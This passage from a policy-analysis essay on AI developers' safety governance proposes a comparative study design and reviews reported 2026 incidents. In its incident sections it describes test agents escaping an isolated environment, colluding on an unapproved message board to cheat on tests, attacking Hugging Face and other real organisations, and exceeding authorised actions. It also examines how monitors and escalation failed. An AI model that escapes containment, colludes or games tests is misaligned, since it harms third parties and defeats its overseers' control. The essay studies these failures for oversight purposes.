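Each case in such a study could be one developer in one year, such as "Anthropic in 2026". The researcher would score each developer's practices in one year and its outcome in the next, as Misangyi and Acharya did with controls and profits, so that the practices precede the outcome. The study should include developers with and without published frameworks, because a sample of the most careful companies would contain few failures.

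The four mechanisms can each supply one condition. The following anchors are one possible calibration.

| Condition | Fully out | Crossover | Fully in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review with power over releases | Only management has a stated say | The board must approve some releases | A board committee can reverse any release |
| Outside scrutiny | Outsiders see only public information | Outsiders get some private access, but less than assurance level 1 | Level 1 |
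| Monitoring of models used internally | The developer logs and checks 10% of use | 50% | 90% |
| Incentives for caution | Whistleblower score of 2 | 5 | 8 |

Every row involves a choice that could change the result. For example, Anthropic is almost exactly at the crossover on internal review. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk competitors already pose. Otherwise, they only receive the report and the decision. A researcher could reasonably score Anthropic at 0.4 or 0.6, and would have to report the results for both scores.

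If "fully in" for outside scrutiny meant level 2 and the crossover lay just above level 1, every developer would count as lacking strong scrutiny, because no developer now exceeds level 1. The condition would then be useless for comparison until some developers reached level 2. With the lower standard in the table, the condition measures something closer to outside testing than to audit, and the researcher should label it accordingly.

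With the anchors in the last row, membership in the set with incentives for caution is 0.67 for Anthropic, 0.65 for Google DeepMind, 0.60 for OpenAI and 0.43 for Meta. Lowering the crossover from 5 to 4.6 would move Meta into the set, and raising it to 5.5 would move OpenAI out. The Future of Life Institute's scores are not precise enough to justify either change or to rule it out. To rely less on written policies, the researcher could exclude any developer credibly reported to have retaliated against a whistleblower in the past 24 months, the period used in the institute's description of best practice. A measure of how pay depends on safety would be better still, but the companies would have to provide it.

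### What would count as a good outcome

The outcome is harder to measure than the conditions, and every candidate has a flaw that could reverse the findings.

**Commitments kept.** Developers write their own commitments and can rewrite them. Google DeepMind's first framework said it "would" pause development in certain circumstances, the next said it "may" do so, and the current version has no such commitment. A developer that removes its promises or never publishes a framework has none to break, so its record would look perfect. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

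A researcher could partly solve this by judging each developer against the strongest version of its promises, even after it has withdrawn them. The Illinois audits may eventually help too, because each auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with its framework. These statements would provide a more uniform measure of the outcome, though developers would still differ in how much they promise in their frameworks. The same law also makes it impossible to compare developers with and without audits.

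Recorded incident counts can mislead, because better monitoring detects a larger share of incidents. Suppose a developer with little monitoring has 20 incidents in a year and detects 20% of them, so it records 4. With good monitoring it has only 10 incidents but detects 80%, so it records 8. The recorded number has doubled even though monitoring halved the true number, so an fsQCA based on recorded incidents would associate good monitoring with failure. Whistleblower protection creates the same problem, because staff who feel safe report more. Companies with more users and more capable models also have more opportunities for incidents, whatever their practices.

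If the researcher knew the detection rates, they could divide by them to recover the true figures (4/0.2 = 20 and 8/0.8 = 10). A developer could estimate its own rate by staging harmless incidents and counting how many its staff or monitors noticed. Without such estimates, the study should use only incidents that outsiders would discover regardless of the developer's monitoring, such as an attack on another company. There are few of these, and several of the 2026 incidents described in the next section came to light because someone was looking.

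**Independent findings.** Outside testers could report how many serious problems they find in each model. But they can do this only where the developer gives them access, and they will probably find more problems where they have more access. Outside scrutiny would then be both a condition in the study and the source of the outcome data. Testers may also work for several companies in the study. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so a weakness in its methods could make all three look safer than they are.

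Public benchmarks avoid the access problem because anyone can run the same test on every released model. However, they measure a model's answers rather than the company's behavior, and the index's reviewers considered a good result little more than basic functionality.

The index's overall grades would be the worst measure of outcomes. They include marks for outside testing, governance and whistleblower policies, so these practices would appear to produce good outcomes simply because the grade counts them. The grade for current harms is less circular, since it covers benchmarks, safeguards, incidents and military use, but it can still mislead. Meta's D- partly reflects harm to children and a $375 million jury finding, which probably result more from its social networks and consumer chatbots than from its review of frontier models.

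### Sixteen rows and too few developers

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, so at least four of the 16 rows would be empty. The number will be higher because some companies will share a row. Applying the anchors above to the nine developers in the index gives roughly the following result.

| Practices in place | Developers |
|---|---|
| All four | OpenAI |
| Outside testing and incentives, perhaps with review | Anthropic |
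| Outside testing and incentives | Google DeepMind |
| Outside testing only | Meta |
| Monitoring only | Z.ai |
| None | xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral |

These placements are based on what the companies disclose. For example, Z.ai has no public monitoring plan, but said in the institute's survey that it analyses all internal use of its models. The nine developers fill five or six of the 16 rows, depending on how the researcher scores Anthropic's board.

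No pair of practices has all four groups that the interaction formula needs among developers whose other two practices are the same. Outside testing and incentives have three of the groups, with four developers that have neither practice, one that has testing alone and at least one that has both. No developer has incentives alone, so nobody can calculate what incentives achieve without testing. The intermediate and parsimonious solutions of fsQCA would fill this gap with an assumption, which could determine whether the two practices seem to need each other.

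Adding more years of data would add fewer new cases than it seems to. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) already covered eight of the nine companies, and their scores correlate at 0.96 with those of July 2026. The top three scores changed by 0.07 points or less. Some of the change also comes from the method, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer. A developer whose practices stay the same will fall into the same row every year, and counting it twice makes a finding look better supported without adding a comparison. A year is informative when a developer adopts or drops one practice and keeps the others.

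The study would also have little protection against chance matches. Suppose four of twelve developers had a good outcome. There are 495 ways to choose four developers from twelve, so a particular combination of conditions shared by exactly four developers would match those with good outcomes by chance only 0.2% of the time. But four conditions give 80 combinations to search, and the simplest correction for that raises the probability to 16%. This correction is too strict, but the result would still be far from convincing. If the data covered several years, a permutation test should shuffle whole developers rather than single years, because one developer's data from different years are not independent.

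A researcher could get more variation by comparing releases instead of years, because some practices differ between models from the same company. For instance, Anthropic ran controlled trials of whether Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with dangerous biological work, but ran none for Opus 4.7. Comparing releases within one company would also hold its leadership and culture roughly constant, which removes many of the differences between well-run and badly run firms. It would not help a researcher study whistleblower protection, board powers or pay, because these are usually the same for all of a company's models.

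## What the incidents and decisions of 2026 show

There are too few developers for a statistical test, so researchers have to rely on single cases. A well-documented case can show how a mechanism worked, including who noticed a problem, whom they told and what happened next. But public cases can't show how often the mechanism works, because successes and failures become public at different rates. Suppose a developer's checks catch 15 of 20 dangerous situations in a year. If the public hears about four of the five failures but only three of the 15 successes, the checks failed in 57% of the known cases, although the true failure rate is 25%. Public cases can also understate the failure rate, because failures that nobody notices are never recorded.

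Developers write much of that record. Gear Live (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and took over an obscure German wiki, the company called it "an instance of misalignment", not a security breach. A case labelled that way may be left out of a count of security incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, documented dozens of incidents across the major developers and wants companies to log them systematically.

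### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. They were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment, used a security tool to watch for unusual activity, and had staff on call to respond. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its products use, so that the test would show what the models could do without them. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not run on these tests. The table follows the sequence in OpenAI's technical report.

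| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were still unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | The security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
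| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | The security tool raised another alert | OpenAI stopped the tests, and the next day connected them to the attack |

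The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, so OpenAI had three warnings before the attack. Detection worked each time, although people understood only part of what they had found. Escalation and action were weaker. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from OpenAI's report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face itself caught and contained the attack, and disclosed it five days before OpenAI named its own models as the cause.

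This is the chain from the earlier arithmetic, in which a warning achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. OpenAI believes its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the test continued.

OpenAI changed both steps. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff let the June test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule makes pausing the default for these alerts. The rule may also give engineers more incentive to halt an important test, since they risk less blame for a false alarm if they followed a rule than if they acted on a hunch.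 Better monitors and the pause rule are probably complements, because the rule makes staff act on more warnings and accurate monitors keep it from halting too much harmless work.

Isolation and monitoring interact differently, because monitoring is most useful when isolation fails. If agents escape in 1 of every 1,000 tests, monitoring that stops 80% of escapes will stop an average of 0.8 per 1,000 tests. If they escape in 50 of every 1,000, it will stop 40. A company whose test environment seems secure might reasonably spend little on monitoring it, but that decision becomes more dangerous as models get better at escaping.

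METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour and took no payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat and that 700 joined the attack. OpenAI set the period under investigation, July 7 to 13, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The explanation of why nobody stopped the tests therefore comes from OpenAI, with help from advisers it hired. That explanation is easier to believe where it embarrasses the company, as with the June alert, than where it says the new monitors succeeded on an incident their designers had already studied.

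The three investigators had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that the investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. A model reviewing its own transcripts may overlook what it overlooked when producing them, so the same weakness could have affected both the behaviour and the investigation of it.

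Earlier outside testing was no substitute for internal monitoring. On June 26, the day before the alert, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. METR had access to that model, but the problem was developing inside OpenAI's test environment, mainly with a different model that OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it began much earlier in development.

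An outside check can do more when it examines the monitoring itself. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between July 21 and August 11, and they found several new flaws, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. METR also found flaws in a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March. Such audits complement monitoring because each repair raises the share of problems that the monitor catches.

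### Tests that reached real companies

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI also had other incidents, involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a firm that tests models for developers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records OpenAI's statement that these were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

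Irregular has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but that alone does not establish that one faulty set-up caused both companies' incidents. If one did, the incidents would be a common-cause failure, and a researcher should not count them as two independent pieces of evidence about the developers' practices. Even an excellent internal review at each company could miss a mistake in a test environment that someone else built.

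A test run by an outside firm also divides responsibility. The firm knows how it built the environment, while the developer knows what its model can do and may have better tools for monitoring it. In Anthropic's case, the safeguards were the limits of the test environment and any monitoring by either side. The limits failed, and some of the break-ins evidently went undisclosed for months. Each side may have expected the other to notice a problem, as free-riding reviewers do, or they may simply have misunderstood who was monitoring the model.

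Anthropic said in August that it had responded by halting external hacking tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. A more lasting remedy would be a contract that names who watches the model during a test and who may stop it. One advantage of sharing an evaluator is that a firm that corrects a mistake for one client can protect the others, if confidentiality terms let it warn them.

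### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Each step seems to have worked here, since the tests found a problem, the result reached people with the authority to stop the release, and they stopped it. Testing and the authority to stop were complements, as in the earlier arithmetic.

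It is harder to explain why this warning led to a stop when the one in June did not. By September OpenAI had new escalation rules, but it was also getting far more public attention. It had already paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause on work with its most capable models after an agent in a training run contacted an outside service without permission on September 20. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The new rules, outside scrutiny and the seriousness of the test results could each explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Short and Toffel found that self-policing works better under surveillance, which makes outside scrutiny a plausible explanation, but one case is not enough to separate the three.

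Shelving a model's public release also does not reduce the risks of using it inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so even a perfect release review would not have prevented the attack. Release review and monitoring of internal use mostly protect against different harms, so doing one well is a poor reason to do less of the other.

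### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

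Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on and set the pace. Critics thought the company was abandoning its most important promise when keeping it became expensive. Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development, and Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. OpenAI and Anthropic both still paused some of their work voluntarily that summer, but they did so after something had gone wrong, and no outsider could have held them to it in advance.

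The old pledge strengthened the action link of the chain, and the Risk Reports strengthen the detection link. If the two are complements, weakening action makes the reports less valuable. However, the pledge may also have weakened detection, by giving assessors a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Suppose that under the pledge, assessors admitted to inadequate safeguards 30% of the time and the company then always paused, so that it paused in 30% of the cases where it should. If assessors without the pledge admit the problem 80% of the time, the company must act on more than 37.5% of those admissions (0.3/0.8) to pause more often than it did before. Which policy is better therefore depends on how often assessors admit the problem and how often the company then acts, and nobody has published these figures for either policy.

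Outside review might keep the reports honest, but its timing limits its influence. METR published its review of the February report's section on automated research on May 8 and its review of the same section in the August report on November 5, each at least nine weeks after the report. Because major releases are so frequent, a public review on that schedule may come too late to influence the decision it concerns, though it can still influence the next one.

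### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to advance its models more slowly. As a first step he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

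Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess, which addresses one of the conflicts of interest that Brundage and colleagues identified. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the two arrangements whose published terms are clearest. It draws on Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Mother Jones.

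| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for categories such as customer data and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff |
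| Publication | Anthropic has no veto and can remove only narrow categories of information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. Other evaluators, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrower work and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

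At OpenAI, METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. The research lab Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz considers its role closer to contract work than to independent assessment. He welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, although they may satisfy the White House accord.

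The restrictions on talking to staff are especially important given the Hugging Face incident, in which one internal team knew something in May that the leaders of the July response did not. An evaluator free to talk to anyone might have learned of it and told the board, providing a second route for escalation. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This makes whistleblower protection less useful to the assessment, because an employee with something to report cannot speak to the assessor privately. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet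 and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners work in bigger teams and have a regulator's backing. METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment for such assessments, but it still depends on the developer for access, and a company could decline to invite a critical evaluator back.

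Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence development decisions. The terms the companies have described cover access and publication, and none gives an evaluator a vote on whether to train or release a model. A critical finding will therefore stop a release only if the developer's leaders act on it, or if they expect its publication to harm them more than a delay would.

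METR is due to work inside both companies under different terms. Its reports could be compared, as audit firms' reports under two systems were in Gujarat. The comparison would be much weaker, because nobody assigned the terms at random and a harsher report on one company might simply mean that its models behaved worse.
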